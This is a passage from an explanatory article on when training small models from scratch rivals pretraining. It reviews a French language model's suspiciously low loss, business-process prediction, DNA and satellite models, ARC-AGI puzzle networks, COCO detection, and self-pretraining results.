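The best language models don't have losses near 0.037 either. In OpenAI's post, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI measured these losses on held-out computer code, which is usually easier to predict than prose because it is full of repeated names and fixed patterns. Charlet's model, with about 50 million parameters and 5 MB of French, supposedly had a loss a twentieth of the lowest of these. That gap is too large to come from differences between tokenisers, which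 might explain a factor of two.

The near-zero losses are therefore almost certainly not losses on unseen text. Charlet's own explanation supports this. Even if a network of this size can store the whole dataset, it has not stored passages it never saw. If memorisation produced a test perplexity of 1.0, the test passages must have been in the training text.

A few duplicated paragraphs couldn't bring the average loss down to 0.037 nats. If the model predicted the repeated tokens perfectly and had the same loss as Cadence on the rest, 3.36 nats, about 99% of the test tokens would have to be repeats.

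Charlet doesn't describe how the text was divided into training and test sets, or any check for overlap. An overlap this large can happen by accident. One common cause is cutting a text into sequences that start every few tokens and then assigning them to the two sets at random. Neighbouring sequences share most of their content, so nearly every test sequence closely resembles one in the training set.

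GPT-2's results don't fit this explanation very well, though. If both models had the same split, GPT-2 also trained on most of the test text, and its test loss should have fallen as it learned that text, but the loss stayed at about 2.93 for all three larger datasets. Perhaps GPT-2 had fewer passes through the data, or a different split.

A programming error could also explain the numbers. During training, a transformer processes every position in a sequence at once, so the input already contains the next token that the model is supposed to predict at each position. The causal mask blocks each position from using later tokens. If the mask is missing or faulty, the model can copy the answer from its input, and its loss will approach zero on any text, including text it has never seen. The same thing happens if the programmer forgets to shift the targets by one position, because the model then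 only has to repeat the current token. An error like this in the new model's code would not affect GPT-2, and would also explain why the loss kept falling on larger datasets, where the new model had more updates in which to learn to copy.

However, Charlet saw the model write out training passages word for word. A model that had only learned to copy the next token from its input would produce nonsense when asked to write, because there would be no next token to copy. Charlet's observation therefore supports overlap, while GPT-2's results support a programming error. The article doesn't contain enough detail to decide between these explanations, and both could be true.

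Simple tests would settle it. If changing the last token of a sequence alters the predictions at earlier positions, the mask is faulty. Searching the training text for long strings from the test text would reveal overlap. The most convincing test would use French written after Charlet assembled the collection. Ivanov took this precaution, using only text from after the knowledge cutoffs of all 19 models.

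### The threshold between 5 and 10 MB

Memorisation doesn't explain the threshold even if we take the scores at face value. Charlet's text gives a perplexity of 1.0 for both of the small datasets where training from scratch won, but the table gives 151.6 at 1 MB, which must be right because it matches the test loss of 5.021. The perplexities of 1.0 in the table are at 5, 10 and 20 MB. There are therefore signs of memorisation in both of the defeats but only one of the two wins.

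The model failed to memorise only the smallest dataset, which is strange because that dataset had the least to store. A likely reason is that the model trained too little. The article doesn't report the number of passes over the data, but if Charlet used the same number for every dataset, the model had a fifth as many updates on 1 MB as on 5 MB.

Between 5 and 10 MB, Charlet's rule lowers dropout from 30% to 20% and doubles the learning rate. Less dropout generally means more overfitting, and the overfitting score of the model trained from scratch rises from 0.12 to 1.74 over the same step. This rise accounts for almost all of the fall in the model's generalisation score. Charlet meant the settings to suit each dataset, but because they changed along with the amount of data, we can't tell which caused the change in scores. Running the 10 MB experiment again with the 5 MB settings would have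 helped to separate the two effects.

The trend in overfitting is suspicious. More data normally means less overfitting, but GPT-2's overfitting score rises with every increase in data, from 0.38 at 1 MB to 1.10 at 20 MB. Its test loss barely changes between 5 and 20 MB, although four times as much French should have lowered it at least a little. Charlet doesn't mention early stopping. If the runs on larger datasets went on too long, GPT-2's results on those datasets are worse than they needed to be.

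There are also very few data points. Charlet tested no dataset between 5 and 10 MB, and reports a single figure for each model on each dataset, without indicating how much it would vary between runs. The Cadence model card warns that a ranking based on one run per model could change with more runs. The same caution applies to a lead of 1.2 points at 1 MB.

The table therefore gives no good reason to train from scratch on 3 MB of French. Both test losses are believable for unseen text only at 1 MB, where GPT-2 did better. That agrees with the usual advice, although GPT-2 was also the larger model, and the model trained from scratch may have had too few updates to learn much.

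## Cases where models trained from scratch matched or beat pretrained ones on unseen data

Better evidence for training from scratch comes from tests on data kept out of training. In these tests, small models with no pretraining could match much larger pretrained ones at predicting business processes and classifying DNA, and could outscore many 2025 language models on abstract puzzles.

### Predicting the next step in a business process

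Companies and public bodies often log how they handle each case, such as a loan application, as a sequence of events. Each event has an activity ("application submitted"), a time and sometimes details such as an amount. Weytjens and Weber tested how well different models predict the next activity from the events so far in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026). They used seven public logs and set aside 20% of each for testing, with a splitting method that prevents information leaking between the test set and the rest.

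The pretrained models were four of the GPT-2 type, with 39 to 774 million parameters, and three from Alibaba's newer Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 4 billion. Weytjens and Weber also trained ten small transformers from scratch, with 0.1 to 85 million parameters, and four LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The simplest competitor was a counting rule that predicts whichever activity most often followed the current one in the training data.

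Two of the GPT-2 models each had the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads as one of the small transformers, which allows a close to matched comparison. Pretraining helped on some logs and hurt on others, with no consistent pattern at either size. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones, and neither did Qwen-3 over GPT-2.

Weytjens and Weber scored the models in two ways. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Macro-F1 gives each activity a score that combines how many of its occurrences the model caught with how often its predictions of that activity were right, and then averages over all activities, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The fine-tuned language models were more accurate than the LSTMs overall, but they had a clearly better macro-F1 on only one log. They beat the counting rule on two logs out of seven:

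| Event log | Cases | Different activities | Share of predictions that start from the ten commonest histories | Language models beat the counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications, 2012 | 9,487 | 37 | 24% | Yes |
| Building permits, 2015 | 4,411 | 324 | 5% | No |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 29,306 | 63 | 14% | Yes |
| Purchase orders, 2019 | 156,072 | 41 | 59% | No |
| Prepaid travel costs, 2020 | 1,791 | 30 | 45% | No |
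| Travel permits, 2020 | 6,847 | 52 | 28% | No |
| Requests for payment, 2020 | 5,701 | 18 | 78% | No |

A case's history is the sequence of its activities so far. In the log of payment requests, ten histories account for 78% of all predictions, so a model mostly has to learn what usually follows each of those ten. Pretraining on web text can help very little with that. Every model struggled on the building permit log because it has 324 activities and hardly any history occurs twice. In the two loan logs, activities before the last one also helped predict the next, but the small transformers learned this from scratch.

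Weytjens and Weber also tried to pass on the benefit of pretraining through distillation. They trained each small transformer both to predict the correct answers and to match the probabilities of the best fine-tuned language model. On average, most of these transformers did worse than when trained on the correct answers alone.

### What is lost with the vocabulary

The language models in this study never received the names of the activities. GPT-2's input layer normally holds a table with one list of numbers, or vector, for each token in its vocabulary. During pretraining, tokens with related meanings come to have similar vectors, and much of what the model learns about words depends on this table. Weytjens and Weber replaced it with a randomly initialised table that had one vector per activity (37 for the 2012 loans). GPT-2 also uses this table to compute its output probabilities, so the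 output layer was new as well.

Given the words "application declined", a language model might predict, as a person would, that the case is nearly over. After the replacement, it receives only an arbitrary vector and has to learn from the log what usually comes next, just as a small transformer trained from scratch does.

Only the middle layers carry over from the pretrained model. They may have learned something useful for any sequence, such as how to look back for an earlier event of the same kind, but they learned it on vectors from the old table. Weytjens and Weber conclude that fine-tuning didn't overcome this mismatch, and that the processes were too simple to need a large model.

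The fine-tuning settings may have further hurt the pretrained models' results. After pilot experiments, Weytjens and Weber chose a learning rate of 0.005 for all but the largest GPT-2 model, which is 50 to 100 times the rates Charlet used for GPT-2. A rate that high would quickly overwrite pretrained weights. This may be why Weytjens and Weber got their best results by freezing every block of layers except the first and last, which worked at least as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

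The result therefore applies to language models whose vocabulary has been removed. Other researchers keep the meanings of the words by writing each event out as text and fine-tuning the model on it. Weytjens and Weber did not test this approach, but they point out that it has a problem too, because the public logs may already be in the pretraining data.

### DNA, satellite images and time series

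In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretrained models did better than a well-tuned model trained only on the target dataset, across more than 50 tasks in three fields. Most of the pretrained models had learned from data of the same kind as the target task. Models for DNA, for instance, had trained on up to 20.5 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. A mismatch between the pretraining data and the target data therefore can't explain the results.

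For DNA and satellite images, the program started from standard convolutional networks and automatically adjusted the kernel size and dilation rate of each layer. A convolutional layer slides a small window along its input. The kernel size is the number of positions the window covers, and the dilation rate is the spacing between them. A wide spacing lets a layer connect parts of a DNA sequence that are far apart. After choosing these values for each task, the program tried 200 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and dropped the weak ones early. It used only the target dataset throughout.

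Forecasting needed an even simpler model. Linear autoregression, a method about a century old, predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the latest ones:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = α₀ + α₁xₜ + α₂xₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₁₂xₜ₋₅₁₁

This tuned model has 513 parameters, and Xu and colleagues found that its success depended on using hundreds of past steps. A popular automated method of the same family usually uses about five. Its average error was 0.896, against 0.551 for the tuned model, so pretrained forecasters look impressive when compared with it.

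Xu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with only 20% of the training data. The table lists their tuned model in each field alongside some of the best pretrained ones.

| Field | Model | All the training data | 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (average score, higher is better) | From scratch | 0.761 | 0.595 |
| | Caduceus-PH, pretrained | 0.725 | 0.610 |
| | Nucleotide Transformer, pretrained | 0.700 | 0.656 |
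| Satellite images (average accuracy in %, higher is better) | From scratch | 77.85 | 71.49 |
| | CROMA-Large, pretrained | 78.03 | 73.13 |
| | DOFA-Large, pretrained | 78.80 | 74.26 |
| Time series (average error, lower is better) | From scratch | 0.551 | 0.559 |
| | TTM, pretrained | 0.538 | 0.549 |

With all the data, training from scratch beat pretraining outright only on DNA. Most of that lead came from the ten tasks, out of 18, that concern histone modifications, which are chemical changes to the proteins that DNA winds around. On these, the model trained from scratch averaged 0.69 and the Nucleotide Transformer 0.57. On the other eight, which involve finding features such as the start of a gene, the Nucleotide Transformer was slightly ahead, with 0.86 against 0.85.

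Xu and colleagues did not tune the models equally in every field. For DNA, they took the scores of most pretrained models from earlier publications and tuned only their own. For satellite images, they fine-tuned every pretrained model themselves at four learning rates. As is usual for these models, they used no validation set, which probably favoured the pretrained models.

Xu and colleagues describe their models as still competitive with 20% of the data, but on DNA two pretrained models overtook the one trained from scratch. The Nucleotide Transformer went from 0.06 behind it to 0.06 ahead, and Caduceus-PH also passed it. A third pretrained model, HyenaDNA, fell to 0.516 and came last, so pretraining on DNA did not guarantee a good result. For satellite images, the lead of the best pretrained model grew from about 1 percentage point to nearly 3. Both changes fit the usual advice, even though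 a fifth of the data still meant 1,100 to 10,700 examples per DNA task.

Forecasting was different because the linear model has only 513 parameters and doesn't need many examples. Losing 80% of the data raised its error by only 0.008, and it stayed about as close to the best pretrained model as before.

These comparisons used 2024 models, so they can't settle which approach leads in 2026. More recent evidence from other scientific fields, such as Li and colleagues' heart-recording experiments, favours pretraining, and pretrained models now lead on brain recordings too.

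### Learning a puzzle from its own examples

A single puzzle is an extreme case of a small dataset. ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by extending a green line until it meets a red one. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every square right.

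Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, trained a separate network from random weights for each puzzle, using no other data. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. It solved 20% of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of a puzzle. Its input is random noise, and training adjusts the average and spread of that noise for the puzzle as well as the network's weights. The network turns the noise into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. The loss has two parts:

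loss = information in the adjusted noise + surprise at the known grids

The first part measures how far the adjusted noise has moved from ordinary noise. The second measures surprise, as a language model's loss does, but for the colours of squares. Storing each square's colour separately would make the first part large, whereas a rule that generates many squares at once takes much less information. Training therefore favours rules, and the network fills in the missing grid with the rule's output.

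Liao and Gu trained a network on a puzzle in which the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. By the end of training, 14 of the 18 components of the network's input carried no information. The other four held the positions of the lines between the boxes and a small table that matched colours to directions.

CompressARC's performance depends heavily on its architecture. If someone rotates a puzzle or swaps its colours, CompressARC's output changes in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn each version separately. Liao and Gu also designed its layers for operations that are common in these puzzles, such as moving a shape by one square. When they trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on each puzzle's examples, it solved only 0.75% of the puzzles. CompressARC had no pretraining, but its designers had studied the benchmark's training puzzles to decide what to build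 in, so they supplied some of what pretraining might have.

### Training on many puzzles at once

Other small networks train on hundreds of puzzles together. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, has 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that it scored 41% on the public evaluation set. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and found that it solved 32%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, it solved 2%.

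According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM trained on 960 puzzles: 400 from the benchmark's training set, 160 from a related collection and the 400 evaluation puzzles themselves. For the evaluation puzzles, training included the example pairs but not the answers, which is fair because a human solver also sees the examples. But the network learns to associate each puzzle's own code with a rule, so HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose examples weren't in its training data.

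ARC Prize then trained HRM on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, and the score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that transfer from other puzzles contributed little and that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the test puzzles. "Memorising" is a loose word for this, since the answers were never in the training data and the network had to apply each rule to a new grid. The benefit from other puzzles was also sizeable, since adding 560 related ones raised the number solved by about a third.

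HRM's unusual architecture made little difference, as an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of it. Repeatedly feeding the network's answer back into it to improve the answer mattered much more, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Augmentation, which creates extra versions of each puzzle by rotating, flipping or recolouring it, also mattered much more than the architecture.

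*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and 7 million parameters and feeds its answer back into itself up to 16 times. TRM used the same puzzle collections as HRM, with 1,000 augmented versions of each puzzle, and reached 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM also learned to solve very hard Sudokus from only 1,000 training puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that kept it valid. It solved 87.4% of 423,000 test puzzles. A version with four layers instead of two, using about the same amount of computation, solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the larger version's lower score to overfitting.

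A more ordinary network can do about as well on ARC-AGI. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that took an hour and a half to train from scratch on one consumer graphics card. It too was trained on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, with the answers hidden.

### How the puzzle networks compare with language models

In 2025 these scores were better than those of many pretrained language models. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM's 44.6% was higher than the 15.8% of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the 37.0% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lower than the 66.7% of xAI's Grok 4. DeepSeek R1 and two other language models solved none of the Sudokus.

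Language models have since overtaken the small networks by a wide margin. The November 2026 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Examples from one puzzle | 0.75% | – |
| CompressARC | Examples from one puzzle | 20% | about 4% |
| HRM | 960 puzzles | 41% (32% on hidden puzzles) | 5% (2% on hidden puzzles) |
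| TRM | 960 puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Training and evaluation puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Broad pretraining | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | Broad pretraining | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The comparison is uneven because the models differ enormously in size, and the small networks were mostly scored on the public puzzles, whereas ARC Prize tests language models on hidden ones. Language models may also have seen many similar puzzles in training. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that a version of Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour codes correctly in testing, although the prompt didn't mention them. ARC Prize thinks this familiarity helps but doesn't know by how much.

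Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a high score either. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ARC Prize listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1, about half of TRM's score. But on the harder benchmark, the best pretrained models now solve more than 90% of the puzzles, while the small networks solve less than 10%. The small networks still learn a remarkable amount from very little data, but their results no longer show that training from scratch works best on these puzzles.

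### Why training from scratch worked

Pretraining helped least on the event logs, which had nothing in common with web text once the activity names were removed. A mismatch between pretraining and target data can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained DNA models had trained on DNA and still did worse than models trained from scratch when the target datasets were at full size.

Some of the tasks also had a simple structure. One previous activity was often enough to predict the next, and a weighted sum could forecast a time series nearly as well as a network with millions of parameters. When a model that small fits the task, it can't overfit much. Pretraining is then less useful as a way to restrict the weights, which was one of its main benefits in the experiments by Erhan and colleagues.

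On more complex tasks, much of the models' success came from their architecture. The tuned convolutional networks for DNA had windows suited to each task, and CompressARC had the symmetries of the puzzles built in. Hand-built knowledge can even work without any training. In a table of methods that Liao and Gu compiled, a brute-force search through possible rules solved 40% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

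An architecture that suits one task may be useless for another, even when the two look similar. Jolicoeur-Martineau built one version of TRM with attention, the mechanism that selects which parts of the input a transformer combines, and another with fixed connections between the squares of the grid. The attention version solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and the fixed version solved 87.4%. On large mazes, the attention version solved 85.3% and the fixed version solved none.

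A few megabytes of French have none of these advantages. The next word depends on grammar, meaning and facts about the world, and nobody knows how to build all of that into a small network by hand. Even poorly matched pretraining can help in this setting, as de Souza and colleagues found for Spanish. The successes on event logs and puzzles are therefore a weak argument for training a language model from scratch on a small text collection.

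## The view that pretraining mainly speeds up training

Most of the successes of training from scratch described so far depended on a simple task or on an architecture designed for it. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained standard image networks from random weights, changed little except the length of training, and matched the accuracy of pretrained networks. On this view, pretraining mainly speeds up training, and a network trained from scratch can catch up by training for longer. In the same experiments, however, longer training was not enough below a certain dataset size.

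### Object detection without pretraining

Kaiming He and colleagues studied object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The usual score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the network finds most objects, makes few false detections and places its boxes accurately. Most experiments used COCO, a dataset of 118,000 training pictures with about seven labelled objects in each. Standard practice was to start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet pictures.

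Training from scratch needed two changes to this practice. One was a different kind of normalisation. Batch normalisation, the popular method, rescales the numbers passing through a layer using their average and spread across the batch. Detectors need large pictures, so only two fitted on each processor, too few for a reliable average. Fine-tuning can avoid the problem by keeping the averages from pretraining, which a network trained from scratch doesn't have. He and colleagues therefore either pooled the averages across all processors or used group normalisation, which calculates them within each picture. They did the same for the pretrained networks to keep the comparison fair.

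The other change was to train for longer. After 180,000 updates, a typical length for fine-tuning, the network trained from scratch had an AP of 36.8 and the pretrained one had 40.3. After 540,000 updates, the network trained from scratch had 41.3 and the pretrained one had 41.1. Anyone who had stopped at 180,000 updates would have concluded that pretraining raised AP by 3.5 points.

Pretraining also counts as training, so giving the network trained from scratch three times as many updates is less unfair than it may look. Pretraining typically involves 100 passes over the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet. Even with the long schedule, the network trained from scratch processed only about a fifteenth as many pictures in total as the pretrained one, but about the same number of pixels, because COCO pictures are much larger.

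The result held for bigger networks, the largest of which reached 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining. When He and colleagues counted only boxes that overlapped closely with the true ones, training from scratch was ahead by about a point. They argue that pretraining teaches little about where things are because ImageNet's labels give the contents of a picture but not their positions. On another task that depends on position, finding points on the human body, the network trained from scratch caught up without extra training.

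### Where longer training stops helping

He and colleagues then repeated the comparison on smaller parts of COCO:

| Training pictures | AP from scratch | AP with pretraining | Pretraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 6.4 |

For the smaller datasets, *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* chose the settings that worked best for the pretrained network and reused them for the one trained from scratch. This favoured pretraining, which makes the ties at 35,000 and 10,000 pictures more convincing, but the gains from pretraining on the smallest datasets are probably overstated. A separate search for the network trained from scratch on 1,000 pictures raised its AP from 3.5 to 5.4, still far below the pretrained network's 9.9.

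On those 1,000 pictures, the network trained from scratch eventually reached the same training loss as the pretrained one, but it did much worse on new pictures. The problem was generalisation rather than optimisation, so more training would not have fixed it. Pretraining must have contributed something besides speed. It may have acted as a regulariser, as in the experiments by Erhan and colleagues, or ImageNet may have supplied information that 1,000 pictures don't contain. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

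Training from scratch also failed to catch up on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset. The pretrained network scored 82.7 after 18,000 updates, while the one trained from scratch scored 77.6 after 144,000 and did not improve with more. PASCAL VOC has 15,000 training pictures, more than the 10,000 that were enough on COCO, but only 2.3 objects per picture. He and colleagues suspect that having few objects per picture has the same effect as a shortage of pictures. PASCAL VOC's total of about 35,000 objects supports this, since it falls between the roughly 70,000 in 10,000 COCO pictures, where training from scratch caught up, and the 25,000 in 3,500 pictures, where it didn't.

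### Benefits that accuracy leaves out

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that accuracy on ordinary test images is too narrow a measure. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and pretrained on ImageNet images shrunk to the same size.

| Measure (%) | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
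|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 87.3 | 87.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy on adversarial pictures | 45.8 | 57.4 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| Average error after training on wrong labels | 28.7 | 15.9 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| Calibration error | 6.4 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 3.6 |

The first two rows come from the same networks. An adversarial picture has small changes to its pixels, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Pretraining left the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged but made them much more accurate on adversarial ones. This gain required adversarial pictures during both pretraining and fine-tuning, so an ordinary pretrained network would not have provided it.

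Calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Pretraining more than halved this error on both datasets.

The experiment with wrong labels is the most direct challenge to the advice to train for longer. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, varied that share from none to all, and averaged the error on correctly labelled test pictures. With many wrong labels, a network trained from scratch first improved and then got worse as it memorised them, so longer training couldn't close the gap with the pretrained networks. Part of that gap may come from the training schedules, though. The pretrained networks trained on the wrong labels for 10 epochs and the others for 100, which gave the others much more time to memorise. Stopping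 the networks trained from scratch earlier would have made the comparison fairer.

The benefit of pretraining did not depend on familiarity with the target classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed everything related to CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, the average error with wrong labels was 14.5%, slightly lower than before.

### Later results on COCO

Two later studies returned to COCO with stronger networks. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained every network until further training stopped helping. With heavy augmentation of the training pictures, pretraining on ImageNet raised AP from 30.7 to 33.3 on a fifth of COCO, but lowered it from 44.3 to 43.3 on the whole dataset. Fine-tuning was between 1.3 and 8 times as fast as training from scratch. These results broadly agree with those from 2018, but He and colleagues would have predicted a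 tie on a fifth of COCO, which is about 24,000 pictures. The point at which training from scratch catches up evidently depends on the network and its settings.

Zoph and colleagues also trained a detector on COCO, used it to label the objects in ImageNet pictures, and trained a new detector on both sets. This raised AP on the full COCO dataset by 1.3 points, whereas ordinary pretraining had lowered it by 1.0. The ImageNet pictures were therefore useful for detection, even though pretraining a classifier on them had not helped.

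Pretraining on a different task did bring a benefit beyond faster training. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2021), whose contributors include Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár, the three researchers behind the 2018 paper, compares several methods of pretraining a transformer on ImageNet. One method, the masked autoencoder, hides parts of each picture and trains the network to fill them in, without labels.

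| Starting weights | AP, smaller transformer | AP, larger transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Pretrained with ImageNet labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Pretrained by filling in hidden parts | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Networks with random initial weights trained for up to 400 epochs and pretrained networks for up to 100, and each score comes from the best training length. Pretraining with labels still saved time but did not raise the final score. Pretraining by filling in hidden parts of pictures raised the final score on the full 118,000 pictures, and raised it more for the larger network. The claim that pretraining only speeds up training was therefore true only of pretraining on classification with labels, and only when the target dataset was large enough.

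### Pretraining on the target dataset itself

The benefit of learning to fill in hidden parts might come from the task itself rather than from ImageNet. Self-pretraining can test this. The network first learns to fill in hidden parts of the target dataset's own examples, then trains on the same examples with their labels. Like the layer-by-layer pretraining that Erhan and colleagues studied, this uses no outside data, so any improvement has to come from better initial weights.

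In *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) tested self-pretraining on Stanford Cars, which has 8,144 training photos of 196 kinds of car. A transformer trained from scratch classified 35.3% of the test photos correctly. Self-pretraining raised this to 92.8%, slightly more than the 92.2% from pretraining with ImageNet labels. Self-pretraining needed strong augmentation and 5,000 passes over the photos. But pretraining with ImageNet labels was still better for clip art, paintings and sketches.

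For text, *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) compared self-pretraining with pretraining on 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, using ten classification datasets of 27 megabytes to 1.4 gigabytes. Self-pretraining gave better results on seven of the ten datasets with a 14-million-parameter model, and on five with a larger model. On the smallest dataset, a collection of news articles, accuracy was 91.8% from scratch, 94.3% with self-pretraining and 93.7% with pretraining on the books and Wikipedia.

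Outside text still helped on some tasks. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, models reached 65.5% accuracy from scratch, 78.4% with self-pretraining and 82.3% with outside text, so self-pretraining provided about three-quarters of the benefit. On question answering, finding names in text and commonsense reasoning, Krishna and colleagues put self-pretraining's share at 40 to 80%. The rest of the benefit is a rough estimate of how much the outside text added, at least for models of this size.

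### *Never Train from Scratch*

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, applied self-pretraining to the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with very long inputs, including judging a film review letter by letter, classifying a picture presented as a single row of pixels, and deciding whether a path connects two points. Transformers had done badly on it, which encouraged researchers to design other architectures for long sequences.

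With the benchmark's original settings, self-pretraining raised the transformer's average accuracy from 53.7% to 81.3%. Part of that gain came from a weak baseline. A larger transformer with a better way of encoding positions scored 74.3% from scratch and 86.2% after self-pretraining. That roughly matched S4, an architecture designed for long sequences, which scored 86.1% from scratch.

Self-pretraining takes extra time, so Amos and colleagues also compared the two methods with the same total number of epochs. On film reviews, a transformer trained on the labels for 30 epochs reached 79.1% accuracy. With six of the 30 epochs used for self-pretraining, it reached 90.2%. On pictures, using the same share of 150 epochs for self-pretraining raised accuracy from 75.0% to 84.5%. The transformers trained from scratch had also stopped improving before the end of their runs, so a longer schedule like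 the one that worked on COCO would not have helped them.

The relative gain was larger when labelled data were scarce. Amos and colleagues cut the training sets for reviews and pictures to as little as 0.5% of their full size, and self-pretraining improved S4's accuracy by up to 30% on some of the smaller subsets. Pretraining can therefore help most when data are scarce, even if it supplies no outside information.

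Amos and colleagues also tested pretraining on outside data by fine-tuning Pythia, a language model with 70 million parameters pretrained on a large collection of text. Its accuracy averaged 68.0%, compared with 62.8% for the same architecture trained from random weights. Pretraining on text also raised accuracy on images, from 52.6% to 67.4%. English text contains no information about rows of grey pixels, so this gain presumably came from a better starting point for training. Both of Pythia's averages were still well below those of the self-pretrained transformers. The tasks required Pythia to read single letters and pixels instead of its usual tokens, a mismatch like the one in the experiments on business processes.

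### What the labels fail to teach

Amos and colleagues attribute the improvement to better generalisation, because most of their networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly even without self-pretraining. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results on five of the six tasks, but argue that the main obstacle is optimisation. In particular, they argue that training on labels is a poor way to learn the attention weights, which control how a transformer combines the parts of its input.

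In one experiment, Coser and colleagues froze all the attention weights at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network from scratch. If training on the labels normally made those weights more useful, accuracy should have fallen.

| Task | All weights trained | Attention frozen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures (CIFAR-10) | 50.3% | 53.5% |
| Nested arithmetic | 40% | 40% |
| Matching documents | 78% | 78% |
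| Film reviews | 65% | 65% |
| Connected paths | 67.2% | 50.0% |

It made no difference or helped on four tasks. Accuracy fell only on the connected-paths task, where it dropped to chance. This suggests that attention can learn from labels when the task depends heavily enough on attention.

Coser and colleagues then transferred only some of the self-pretrained weights. In a one-layer network, they copied just the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, and left the rest random. Accuracy on pictures was 60.7%, against 48.6% from scratch and 60.3% with all the self-pretrained weights. Copying everything except the query and key weights gave only 50.2%. In deeper networks the attention weights alone weren't enough, because they only work properly with the inputs they learned on. Copying the input and normalisation weights as well recovered nearly all of the gain on pictures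 and just over half of the gain on connected paths.

The self-pretrained attention weights mostly made each position attend to its neighbours. A simplified calculation suggests why labels might not teach this. Suppose that attention starts out uniform over *L* positions, and let Δᵢⱼ be a pattern of changes, positive where position *i* should attend more to position *j* and negative where it should attend less. Suppose also that every row and column of Δ sums to zero, so the pattern moves attention around without changing how much any position receives in total. The slope of each loss as the pattern begins to form is then:

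slope of the label loss = 0

slope of the reconstruction loss = −(1/*L*²) × Σ Δᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ measures how similar the inputs at positions *i* and *j* tend to be. The label loss has no slope because the classifier averages the outputs of all positions before it chooses a class, and the changes cancel out in that average. Filling in hidden parts produces a separate error at each position, so the changes don't cancel. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, which makes the sum positive for a pattern that favours neighbours, and gradient descent strengthens that pattern. The calculation applies only at the very start of training and assumes that attention doesn't depend on the input, so the obstacle it identifies may not be the main one.

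### An easier start is only part of the explanation

Coser and colleagues tested whether self-pretraining teaches anything about the particular dataset by pretraining on connected paths before training on pictures, and vice versa.

| Pretraining | Pictures: training accuracy | Pictures: held-out accuracy | Paths: training accuracy | Paths: held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | 83% | 67% |
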